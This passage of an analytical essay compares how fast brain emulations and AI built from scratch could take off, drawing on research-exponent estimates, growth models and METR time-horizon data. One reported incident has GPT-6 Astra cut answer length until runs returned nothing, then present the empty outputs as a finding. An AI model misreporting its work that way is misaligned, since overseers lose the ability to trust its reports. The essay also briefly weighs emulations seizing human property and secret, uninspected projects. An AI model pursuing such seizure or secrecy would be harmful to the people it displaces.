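If 15 chips is the practical minimum, efficiency could rise about 270-fold, and the 25,000 researchers in the table would become 6.7 million. The equation gives about eight months for this increase if b is 1.5, a little over two years if b is 1, and more than 200 years if b is 0.5. After that, further growth would have to come from more hardware or better minds.

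The price of chips affects how much of this improvement the emulated engineers would make themselves. At today's rental prices, an emulation would have to run on no more than 100 chips to match the cost of a $200-an-hour professional. Human engineers would have to find most of the savings to reach that point, leaving only about a sevenfold improvement for the loop Shulman described. A government could start the loop earlier by running emulations at a loss. If there were a hardware overhang, with chips becoming very cheap before anyone had a working emulation, emulated engineers could take over at once, in greater numbers and with nearly all the savings still to find.

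### Estimates from AI software

Nobody can measure b for emulation yet, but economists and AI researchers have estimated the same exponent for AI software, where they call it r. Here, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r stays above 1 when AI does all the research, progress speeds up even without new hardware.

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates how much the exponent r matters. Suppose AI software takes a month to double just after AI has fully taken over the research. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. If r is 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

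To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software improves with how fast research effort grows. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, mainly used the amount of computing that a finished model needs to reach a fixed score on a test of science questions. Averaged with estimates from training, efficiency grew at a rate of 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale, which is about 2.5-fold. Research staff at leading AI companies grew at a rate of 0.86, or about 2.4-fold. The exponent is therefore

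r = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

The table combines figures from Eth and Davidson with others from Tadepalli's comparison of published estimates.

| Software | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | not given |
| Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.5 |
| Computer vision (three estimates) | 1.2–1.4 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, by data needed | 1.6 | not given |
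| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 | not given |

Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives one of the computer vision estimates, 1.2, which has the widest range. Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below 1.

Eth and Davidson's best guess was that r is between 1 and 4, partly because most of these measurements leave out improvements in what AI can do. They then cut the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers made their past discoveries while computing power was growing rapidly and might have made fewer with a fixed amount. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill criticise the data as weak and the models as misspecified. They find some evidence that r is above 1 but consider it very uncertain,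 and they recommend targeted experiments.

Tadepalli adds a second condition. As well as becoming more efficient at the research tasks it can already do, AI must take over the remaining human tasks fast enough. Otherwise the tasks that only people can do limit overall progress. In 200,000 random draws of the inputs, both conditions held 49 per cent of the time. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are so uncertain.

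### Whether the estimates apply to emulation

Emulation would meet Tadepalli's second condition almost immediately. A healthy emulation of an engineer could do all the research that the engineer did at a desk, so no long period of partial automation would be necessary. But the other condition, efficiency, is more doubtful. It held in 56 per cent of Tadepalli's cases, not much more often than both conditions held together.

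Copying also answers one of Tadepalli's objections to simpler models such as Shulman's. Those models treat many weak researchers as equal to a few strong ones, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. An emulation project could avoid this problem by copying the strongest researcher willing to be scanned.

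The software itself is a worse match, because AI researchers gain largely from better training, while the makers of an emulation would be trimming a simulation of something they may not understand. None of the published estimates covers brain simulation. Simulations of one square millimetre of cortex have sped up greatly since 2018, but better software and new chips both contributed, so we can't calculate b from the speedup alone.

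Experiments might be less of an obstacle for emulation than for other AI. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) models research as a combination of thinking and computing power, with hardware held fixed. If thinking can easily replace computing power, more AI researchers can make up for a lack of new chips. If research needs the two in fixed proportions, extra thinking achieves nothing. According to Tadepalli, existing estimates range from fixed proportions to easy replacement.

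Emulated engineers would experiment mostly by running altered emulations, which would take up chips that could otherwise run engineers. But a brain stays the same size, so a change that halved the computing power needed to run an engineer would do the same for a test subject. AI developers may not get this full benefit because, as Eth and Davidson note, small experiments may become less informative as the leading AI systems grow, so researchers may need larger ones.

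Emulation also avoids the months developers spend training each new AI model. Engineers could change an emulation's code and restart it the same day, but they would still need time to check that the change hadn't harmed the mind. Those checks could limit growth no matter how large b is.

Ord defines the generation time as the time needed to go around such a loop once. He proves that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. With a fixed generation time, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it never becomes infinite.

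Suppose b is 1.5, the project has 25,000 researchers, and every batch of improvements has to pass a test lasting one subjective year. At five times human speed, the project can complete five of these tests per calendar year. The original equation gives an explosion after about ten months. With the tests, the workforce would be only 26 times its original size by then, and about 100 times after a year. It would pass the 270-fold limit after 14 months instead of eight. Long tests would delay this loop by about half a year, which would be useful but would not make the takeoff slow.

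Yudkowsky describes a physical case in which a delay made a much greater difference. In the first nuclear reactor, in 1942, each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow because it depended on a small share of neutrons that were released late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to reach 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

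For emulation, Eth and Davidson's range of 0.5 to 2 is a reasonable first guess for b, but only because nothing better exists. The range includes both a loop that stalls and one that finishes within a year. Ord also points out that models of this kind describe a "labour explosion" more than an intelligence explosion, because they multiply the number of researchers. That description fits emulation particularly well, since a successful loop would produce a collective superintelligence first.

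### How long a leader could stay ahead

Hanson's main objection was that no single project would benefit from the loop for long. He thought news of even a very expensive success would attract enormous investment. Since he couldn't imagine many ways to build an emulation, he expected competitors to copy the method quickly, leaving the leader little more than a year ahead. The first team to make an emulation might not be the first to sell one or to make one cheaply.

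Hanson compared this with earlier transitions. Humans gained a vast lead over chimpanzees because chimpanzees couldn't copy human innovations, whereas farmers and industrialists gained much smaller leads because their neighbours could imitate them. He also recalled Doug Engelbart, a computing pioneer who correctly foresaw that people could use computer tools to build better ones, but who couldn't turn that insight into success for his own team.

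The value of a year's lead depends on the doubling time. The table assumes that b is 1 and that competitors have equal hardware but are always a month or a year behind.

| Doubling time | Leader's advantage if rivals are a month behind | If they are a year behind |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9 years | 1% | 11% |
| 3.3 months | 23% | 12-fold |
| 2.5 days | about 4,000-fold | beyond any plausible limit |

Hanson's objection is convincing for the first row and fairly convincing for the second, provided that secrets leak within weeks. In the last row, one well-kept secret would let the leader reach whatever limit exists before anyone else started.

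Hanson also thought Shulman had made an economic mistake. Yudkowsky had defended Shulman by saying that the leader would get its emulated researchers at wholesale prices while others paid retail. Hanson answered that the true cost of using a product is what its owner could have earned by renting it out. Suppose an emulation costs $50 an hour to run and rents for $200. A leader that keeps it for research gives up $200 an hour, which is also what a competitor would pay to rent it, so the leader gains no special advantage in research.

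That is correct if the leader rents out its emulations. If it keeps all of them, competitors can't hire them and must rely on human engineers. Hanson thought the revenue from selling would be irresistible, even though selling risked leaks. Shulman thought even a company that cared only about profit would wait, because it could lose control of the design by selling, while a few more months of improvement could greatly increase the value of its monopoly.

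Miller pointed out that a competitor with an inferior design could borrow as much as it needed if investors expected it to make a profit eventually. Shulman replied that lenders would have to trust courts to enforce the contract and governments not to seize the company. A borrower that set off an intelligence explosion might also be too powerful for any court to make it repay. Yudkowsky joked that "any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity". Miller's point is a good one if the loop is slow, but if the leader were doubling its workforce every few days, a competitor could not use borrowed money to make up a lost month.

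The leader would have to keep its methods secret to use its advantage. Shulman said companies and armies often manage this for months or longer, especially when the people involved support the organisation's aims. The Manhattan Project failed to keep its secrets from the Soviet Union, partly because some of its scientists sympathised with communism, but was better at keeping them from Nazi Germany. An emulation project could choose loyal people to scan. Hanson doubted that copies would stay united, since even twins fight and people with the same ideology split into factions. He expected a company to choose people for their sanity and earning power, which wouldn't make them unusually loyal.

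A secret project would also need a lot of hardware. Shulman suggested that it could sell music, games and books online through an existing company, without revealing who had made them, and spend the profits on computers. He also suggested that it could secretly approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives who controlled server farms. Getting the hardware secretly looks harder now than in 2008, because running a workforce of thousands would take up a noticeable share of the world's AI chips, and a few companies own most of them.

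Shulman thought a private project would probably not stay private, because he expected any American or Chinese president who understood the technology to nationalise it. He thought a government would sooner let private citizens own nuclear missiles than allow uncontrolled development. A national project would weaken several of Hanson's objections, because it could take over server farms, do without sales and use security law to stop leaks.

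Shulman did not want a race between such projects, and he preferred treaties backed by inspection to trusting the motives of whoever was ahead. If the doubling time were 3.3 months, monthly inspections could probably catch a violation before it gave anyone a decisive lead. But if it were 2.5 days, inspectors would need to be in the building all the time, with the authority to turn off the computers.

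## How fast an economy of copyable workers would grow

An emulation project could also rent out its workers instead of keeping them all for research. Once a copy cost less than a human employee, the size of the workforce would depend on how fast factories could build computers rather than on birth rates. Economists agree that this would raise growth, but their estimates range from a few extra percentage points a year to an economy that doubles every month.

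### Why manufactured workers change growth

Factories can make machines quickly, but machines need people to use them. Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, points out that a person with a thousand machines isn't much more productive than a person with five hundred. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, explain that the scarcer input limits output. Rich countries have therefore grown mainly by making each worker more productive, at about 2 per cent a year.

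Machines that could do everything workers do would remove this limit. In Trammell and Korinek's simplest case,

Y = AK + BL

where Y is output, K is the stock of machines, L is the number of human workers, and A and B are what one machine and one worker produce in a year. As machines multiply, BL becomes a negligible part of the total, and output is roughly proportional to capital. If people reinvest a share s of output and a share d of the machines wears out each year, then

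growth rate = sA − d

Suppose each machine produces half its own value in a year, people reinvest 60 per cent of that output, and 10 per cent of the machines wear out. The economy then grows by 20 per cent a year without any new inventions. If inventors also raise productivity (A), growth speeds up.

Emulations would be machines of this kind. Hanson expects innovation to matter less in their economy than in ours, because more of their growth would come from adding workers and equipment. That economy could therefore grow very fast even if research ran into steep diminishing returns.

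Emulations that did only research, while people did all other work, might not have the same effect. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that each doubling of research effort raises productivity across the economy by a third of a doubling, or three-fifths if researchers' average ability doesn't fall as their numbers grow. As with AI software, growth could sustain itself through research alone only if each doubling of effort at least doubled productivity. Research might have a larger effect if the faster progress in chips and AI software spread widely.

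### Hanson's growth eras

Hanson based his early estimates on a standard growth model and history. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* adds machine workers to a model in which computer prices halve every two years. Output grows at 4.3 per cent a year, doubling every 16 years, until machines can replace people. It then grows at 45 per cent a year, doubling every 18 months, or every 27 months if some jobs remain open only to humans.

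In another version, technology improves as people gain experience of production. Cutting the share of output that depends on human labour from 25 to 24 per cent then makes growth accelerate without limit. Hanson preferred the version with steady growth because he wanted conservative estimates.

The historical method gave a much more dramatic result. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fitted a few exponential curves to estimates of world output over two million years. Hanson preferred a model in which a new era can replace the old one suddenly or gradually, but he also tried a simpler one that adds the curves together.

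| Era | Doubling time, preferred model | Doubling time, simpler model |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | 860 years |
| Early industry, 1730–1903 | not a separate era | 58 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 15 years |
| Possible next era | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | 2.6 weeks to 4 years |

In the preferred model, each era grew roughly 150 to 240 times faster than the one before. Hanson applied the same factors to the industrial growth rate to get a doubling time of about two weeks for the next era. The simpler model splits the industrial revolution into two smaller jumps, and if the next jump is equally small, the economy will take years to double. The forecast depends heavily on how one divides a handful of past changes.

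The preferred model also predicts that industrial growth would keep speeding up towards a doubling time of 6.3 years, which hasn't happened. Christiano's post *Hyperbolic growth* lists a doubling of world output that took 15 years and ended in 1975, a second that took 20 years, and a third that was still incomplete after more than 20. If Hanson's factors applied to an economy growing by 3 per cent a year, the next era's doubling time would be five to eight weeks.

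### Monthly doubling and em wages

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson settled on a doubling time of one month. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes his two main arguments in a critical review for Econlib. The first is based on the sequence of eras, and the second on 3D printers that can print about half their own parts in three days. If the other half took equally long to make, a printer could reproduce itself in a week. If it took ten times longer, the printer would need five weeks. Hanson concluded that present manufacturing could copy itself in a few weeks to a few months.

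Hanson expects the whole emulation era to last only a year or two. At one doubling a month, output would grow 4,000-fold in one year and 17 million-fold in two. When a reader of Caplan's review asked what this output would consist of, Hanson answered that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist. For emulations, that means computers, energy, cooling, buildings and communication.

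Hanson had already explained in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) why emulations would live at subsistence level. He imagined an emulated contract lawyer deciding whether to copy herself. She agrees if the copy could earn enough to find life worth living after repaying a loan for its hardware. She keeps making copies as long as contract lawyers earn more than that, so wages soon fall to the lowest that any such lawyer will accept. Most of the lawyers still working could then be copies of one person.

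In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within roughly four times the cost of renting an emulation's hardware, once employers can choose among copies of about a thousand people and engineers have found about a thousand useful adjustments to them. If the hardware and its power cost $2 an hour, almost all jobs would pay no more than about $8, so a human who needed $15 an hour to live could not compete for them.

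People who owned property would do much better. If $10,000 of shares kept pace with an economy that doubled every month, they would be worth $41 million after a year. Anyone who owned nothing would depend on charity or the state.

Trammell and Korinek are less certain that human wages would fall. People might still earn a good living where customers want a human, as in childcare, sport or religious services. Hanson's growth model also allows for this. Trammell and Korinek expect labour's share of income to fall towards zero, whereas Hanson expects the share paid in wages to rise. These forecasts are compatible because Hanson counts emulations as workers, while Trammell and Korinek count machines as capital.

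### What an emulation would have to earn

A rough calculation, which is not Hanson's, shows what monthly doubling would demand of investors. Suppose owners immediately spend all their profit on more hardware. If each dollar of hardware earns r dollars a year after costs, the stock doubles every ln 2 ÷ r years. To double in a twelfth of a year, r must be

12 × 0.693 = 8.3

so hardware has to earn 8.3 times its own price every year. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner*, similarly argued that a technology could bring on explosive growth early only by greatly raising the return on investment.

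The central estimate for one emulation was 20,000 H100 chips. *GATE* (2025), which describes an economic model built by Epoch AI, gives a price of about $30,000 per chip. If the emulation does the work of a $200-an-hour professional without ever stopping, the figures are:

- price of the hardware: 20,000 × $30,000 = $600 million
- income at human speed: $200 × 8,760 hours = $1.8 million a year
- income at five times human speed: $8.8 million a year
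- income needed for monthly doubling: 8.3 × $600 million = $5 billion a year

The cost of an emulation would therefore have to fall about 600-fold if it ran at five times human speed, or about 3,000-fold if it ran at human speed. It would have to fall further to cover electricity, buildings and repairs. Slower growth would require a much smaller reduction.

| Doubling time | Yearly net income needed, as a multiple of the hardware's price | Fall in cost needed at 5 times human speed | At human speed |
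|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 0.05 | 3-fold | 16-fold |
| 4 years | 0.17 | 12-fold | 60-fold |
| 1 year | 0.7 | 50-fold | 240-fold |
| 1 month | 8.3 | 600-fold | 3,000-fold |

Monthly doubling would require hardware that does one person's work to cost about $210,000, the price of seven chips. That may be achievable eventually. On Carlsmith's central estimate, a single H100 could do the brain's useful work if the program made full use of the chip's AI circuits. If the price of computing halved every two years until the end of 2048, an emulation would become 2,000 times cheaper even without better software.

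But the $200 wage would not last. If competition between copies pushed it down to $20, the hardware for one worker would have to cost $21,000. Chips also earn far too little in their present use. An H100 rented at $2 an hour brings in at most $17,500 a year, or 58 per cent of its price. Even with no running costs, an owner who reinvested everything would need 14 months to double the number of chips.

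### Caplan's objection and the physical bottlenecks

Caplan called monthly doubling Hanson's "single craziest claim". He thought the printer argument had some superficial appeal but left out hundreds of bottlenecks, such as zoning, scarce resources, and essential tasks that emulations did badly and humans had to do at their usual speed. He gave no weight to the sequence of eras because, he argued, almost all fantastic claims turn out to be false. He said he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's growth rate, and he predicted in a second post for Econlib that the world economy would never double in a year.

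Caplan is right that the evidence for monthly doubling is thin. A printer that makes half its parts still depends on the factories that make the other half, and a chip factory is far harder to copy than a printer. But "never" is a strong claim too. In a comment on the second post, Yudkowsky asked which bottleneck could stop the economy from doubling in a year however far technology advanced, and Caplan's list doesn't contain an obvious answer. The list is more persuasive against monthly doubling, which leaves little time to get around each obstacle.

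Construction is one such obstacle. Building something faster usually costs more, and *GATE* has a formula for this extra cost:

total cost = I + aI² ÷ 2K

Here I is the amount of capital added per year, K is the existing stock, and a is roughly the time in which the economy could double its capital without serious extra cost. If a is one year, doubling the stock every month would raise the price of new capital to about five times normal, so hardware would have to earn about five times as much as in the calculation above.

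The economy might run short of energy almost as soon as Hanson expects the era to end. Trammell and Korinek doubt that natural resources will stop growth in the foreseeable future, partly because humanity uses less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth as sunlight. If energy use rose in step with output, an economy growing by 30 per cent a year would take more than 30 years to use as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun. An economy that doubled every month would reach that level in little over a year, unless it became much more energy-efficient.

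Land and raw materials could slow growth even before they ran out. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which 5 per cent of income goes to such fixed resources and nearly all the rest goes to capital. In the long run, output then grows 20 times as fast as technology improves. But for output to keep doubling every month, technology would have to raise productivity by about 50 per cent each year.

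Regulation might be a weaker barrier than Caplan suggests, because it would have to hold everywhere. If a country with 1 per cent of world output allowed emulations and its output began doubling every month, it would overtake the rest of the world in about seven months. Caplan replies that even the most welcoming governments impose plenty of rules, especially on technologies that threaten people in power. The country would also need chips and equipment from abroad, so a few exporting countries could hold it back.

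### Recent models of explosive growth

Most recent research concerns AI in general rather than emulation, and its forecasts are well below Hanson's. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, defines explosive growth as more than 30 per cent a year, enough to double the economy in 2.6 years. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, gives about even odds that widespread automation will produce such growth by the end of the century. It warns that the forecast extends economic models far beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

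The GATE model links spending on chips and research to the share of tasks that AI can do, and that share to economic output. Part of the output then pays for more AI. According to Epoch AI, growth during the period of automation is 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 per cent. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth in the model could exceed 20 per cent when AI could do only 30 per cent of tasks. This surprised them, because they had expected the remaining human tasks to hold back the whole economy.

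Potlogea and Ho then made the model more conservative by assuming that investors were unsure how far automation would go, that AI companies captured only part of the benefit of their research, and that displaced workers could not move to other tasks. Growth was still 12 per cent when AI could do 40 per cent of tasks, and it became explosive near full automation.

| Estimate | Growth per year | Doubling time |
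|---|---|---|
| Recent average | about 3% | 23 years |
| GATE with the cautious assumptions, 40% of tasks | 12% | 6 years |
| GATE, 30% of tasks | over 20% | under 4 years |
| GATE, upper end | about 60% | 18 months |
| Hanson's *The Age of Em* | about 400,000% | 1 month |

GATE's dates are much less believable than its general result. With its standard settings, growth reaches 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. Its optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about 50 times the largest commitments companies had announced. The model leaves out the robots that AI would need for physical work, but it also leaves out progress in other technologies, which would speed up growth.

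Robots would matter less to an emulation economy at first. Hanson guesses that about 80 per cent of emulations would do office work and the rest would control machines, so most could start work as soon as they had computers. But factories have to make those computers, and the economy can't double every month unless the factories also double every month.

Other economists expect much less. RAND, an American research organisation, compared a world in which AI fully replaces workers with one in which it only assists them. Full replacement added an average of 3.8 percentage points to annual growth, and RAND treats its results as an upper bound. If growth rose from 3 to 6.8 per cent, the economy would double in about ten years.

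### Whether this would be a fast takeoff

Christiano's test compares when world output first doubles within four years with when it first doubles within one year. Monthly doubling meets the one-year condition, so the result depends on how long the economy takes to reach that pace. In *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson estimates that this would take about five years.

Suppose the doubling time falls from 15 years to one month over five years, shrinking by the same proportion each year. It would be 5.3 years after one year, 1.9 years after two, eight months after three, and under three months after four. The first one-year doubling would begin about two years into the change, and output would have grown by only about half in the preceding four years. By Christiano's test, this is a fast takeoff. If the change took ten years instead, output would more than double in the four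 years before the first one-year doubling, and the takeoff would be slow.

By Bostrom's definition, even the most extreme growth estimate that any of these economists defends would produce only a moderate takeoff. If the world's hardware could run four million emulations when the first one worked, as it might in the late 2040s, and that number doubled every month, emulations would outnumber today's human population after 11 months. They would outnumber it a hundred to one after about 18 months.

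### Why Hanson considers it orderly

Hanson expects emulations to find this world stable because they would think so fast. In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show, he said that at the typical thousandfold speed, an emulation would experience about a century while the economy doubled once. By then its mind would have become too inflexible to compete with younger workers, and it would retire. From its point of view, the economy would grow more slowly than ours does. Emulations would have plenty of subjective time to write contracts, settle disputes and adjust to new technology.

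The argument depends on emulations running a thousand times faster than humans. At five times human speed, roughly the limit for a detailed emulation on today's chips, a month is only five subjective months. An economy that doubled every month would then double more than 200 times in an 85-year subjective lifetime, which would disorient the emulations as well as everyone else.

Hanson also says that he is describing the world after the transition has settled down. He therefore leaves out the years that matter most for takeoff, the few in which emulations spread, wages collapse and governments decide how to respond. In the era he does describe, the economy would double 24 times in the two years a parliament might take to pass a law.

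Fast thinking would also give conflicts more time to develop. Caplan calculates that if each generation of emulations had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the chance per calendar year would be around 40 per cent. He doubts this would happen, because he expects employers to copy only very docile people. But if emulations were as human as Hanson assumes, a society that seemed stable to them for centuries could still turn against its human owners within calendar months.

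## Whether AI built from scratch also passes gradually through human level

Emulation has a special advantage only if AI built from scratch would not also spend time near human level. Nobody could check this when Sandberg, Bostrom and Eth compared the two technologies between 2011 and 2017, because no AI then came close to human ability across a wide range of work. Today's models do, and they have entered the human range gradually, one kind of work at a time, though they seem to be moving through it in years rather than decades.

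### Why Yudkowsky expected a jump

Yudkowsky has long argued that the human range is narrow. People notice the difference between a slow learner and Einstein because they mostly deal with other people, but the two have almost the same brain, and a chimpanzee is far below both. An AI that kept improving might therefore spend years below the least able person and then quickly pass the most able one. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of how the predictions in their debate turned out, quotes Yudkowsky's forecast of "a fast, local increase in capability" that would take weeks or hours.

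Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about this at length in 2021. Yudkowsky's main evidence was human evolution. A fairly small number of genetic changes turned an ape that could not build anything complicated into one that could build nuclear power stations, although evolution had selected only for skills such as chipping stone and outwitting rivals. He took this as a sign that a small change in design can bring many abilities at once.

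Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, so their usefulness could change abruptly when some other trait improved. AI developers aim at usefulness directly, and customers pay them for each improvement. Christiano therefore expected very powerful AI to arrive and change the world a great deal before incredibly powerful AI arrived. He compared AI to computers, aircraft and semiconductors, all of which started weak and got better as their industries grew.

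Yudkowsky agreed that weaker versions would come first but doubted that they would matter much. He thought a design with 95 per cent of the necessary ideas might have much less than 10 per cent of the effect. For example, he considered a self-driving car that handles 99 per cent of road situations almost worthless economically.

They also disagreed about the board game Go. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 rating points a year. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, so it had made 16 years of progress at that rate in five years. After some adjustments, Christiano guessed that it was about ten years ahead of the trend. He attributed the jump to how little anyone had previously invested in Go. If he is right, jumps are most likely in neglected fields, and so less likely in language models, which have attracted enormous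 investment for years.

### How METR measures progress

The most widely quoted evidence comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. It gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. The standard calculation fits a curve of roughly this form:

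chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the model's time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 27 hours and k is 1, the model succeeds at half of the 27-hour tasks, 80 per cent of the seven-hour tasks and 91 per cent of those just under three hours. The model may finish much faster than a person would.

In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The table adds earlier figures from Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

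| Period | Doubling time | Growth over a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of 2025 | 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| METR's estimate, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Progress has sped up considerably without any single large jump. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for a jump in 2025, because developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. If those arguments were right, an eight-hour horizon by August would not have been surprising. Developers did expand reinforcement learning and also completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, but Greenblatt found that neither produced a very large jump.

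A smooth trend can still surprise people who follow it closely. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. The longest at the time of the forecast was about five hours. Within two months a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already felt much too conservative. METR's figure of 27 hours is close to the original forecast, though it comes from a harder set of tasks. The 12-hour estimate was also very uncertain, with a 95 per cent range of 5 to 66 hours.

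Those wide ranges affect the individual numbers more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data while allowing for errors in the times recorded for humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. A model with a measured horizon of 27 hours might have a true horizon of 12 hours or 62. At the current rate of progress, horizons grow by that factor in about four months. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which might also change the trend.

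Doublings of the time horizon are also not equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks which take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks which take them two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, and some of the rapid early progress was probably less impressive than it looked. But all the growth since March 2025 has been above 30 minutes, where difficulty rises more regularly with task length, so the uneven difficulty of shorter tasks does not explain the recent acceleration.

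### Better than experts and worse than employees

An emulation would have roughly the same mix of abilities as the person it copied, but AI built from scratch has a very different mix. In November 2026, researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The same month, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-standing problem about the limits of quantum computers. Its AI system found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026).

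OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics test. The newsletter Latent Space reported that OpenAI's Greg Brockman declared that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. AGI usually means an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as humans.

Epoch AI then tested leading models on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague, with 100 per cent meaning that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The two best models, one of which was GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reports that Anthropic's Claude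 Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 per cent, but that none of the six models met the standard on any task.

Some of the failures were serious. In a small experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 per cent of runs returned nothing. It then reported the empty responses as a finding about the models it was testing. A person who could do research-level mathematics would be unlikely to make that mistake, or at least to present it as the main result.

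METR found a similar weakness in work that depends on judgement. When it asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Reinforcement learning is a likely reason for the gap. It works best when a computer can check an answer immediately, as it can with most code and much of mathematics. Nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice. Epoch AI found that AI progress had recently accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that other skills may not have sped up in the same way.

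Time horizons may therefore overstate how well AI does ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. For tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. If horizons at work were growing as fast as METR's, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 18 months. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon is growing more slowly than the extrapolation, so the delay is getting longer.

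Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, calls the result "Jagged AGI". In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he describes asking the model to turn a small keyboard with a few lights into a games console. It wrote six playable games on the first attempt without any public instructions. When he asked it to recreate a famously demanding literature course taught by the poet W. H. Auden, its first version was accurate but joyless. It fixed each problem within minutes but did not notice any of them by itself.

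### Thousands of small thresholds

These results make it hard to say when AI reached human level. It passed most people at some tasks years ago, has recently passed the best mathematicians on some problems, and still does other work worse than an ordinary employee. The date would be much easier to identify for a faithful emulation, which would become able to do nearly all of one person's desk work at about the same time.

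Individual tasks can still have sharp thresholds. Work that meets 65 per cent of Epoch's requirements fails, because somebody has to find and fix the mistakes. Once a model reliably meets all the requirements, that person is no longer needed. Epoch has already seen this happen with basic charts. Hong and colleagues removed them from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

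AI reaches the thresholds for different tasks at different times, so their combined effect is fairly smooth. Suppose an office does 1,000 kinds of task, each of which AI can automate only after reaching some fixed level of quality. If AI crosses 20 of these levels each month, the office will change steadily for about four years, even though each task switches overnight. If the office were waiting for emulations instead, a large share of the 1,000 might switch in the same month. Christiano's expectation of gradual change can therefore be correct for all the tasks together, even though Yudkowsky's point about the self-driving car is correct for many of them separately.

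The transition might not stay smooth until the end, because some of the remaining human tasks may delay all the others, just as slow experiments would delay fast emulated researchers. Automating the last few tasks, probably the ones that need judgement, could matter more than automating all the earlier ones.

### Continuous does not mean slow

Even smooth progress would take AI through the human range quickly at a doubling time of 3.6 months. The table extends METR's trend from 27 hours and counts 2,000 working hours as a year. The right-hand column uses the older doubling time of 210 days.

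| Time horizon | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 210 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 2.6 | 9 months | 18 months |
| One working year | 6.2 | 22 months | 3.6 years |
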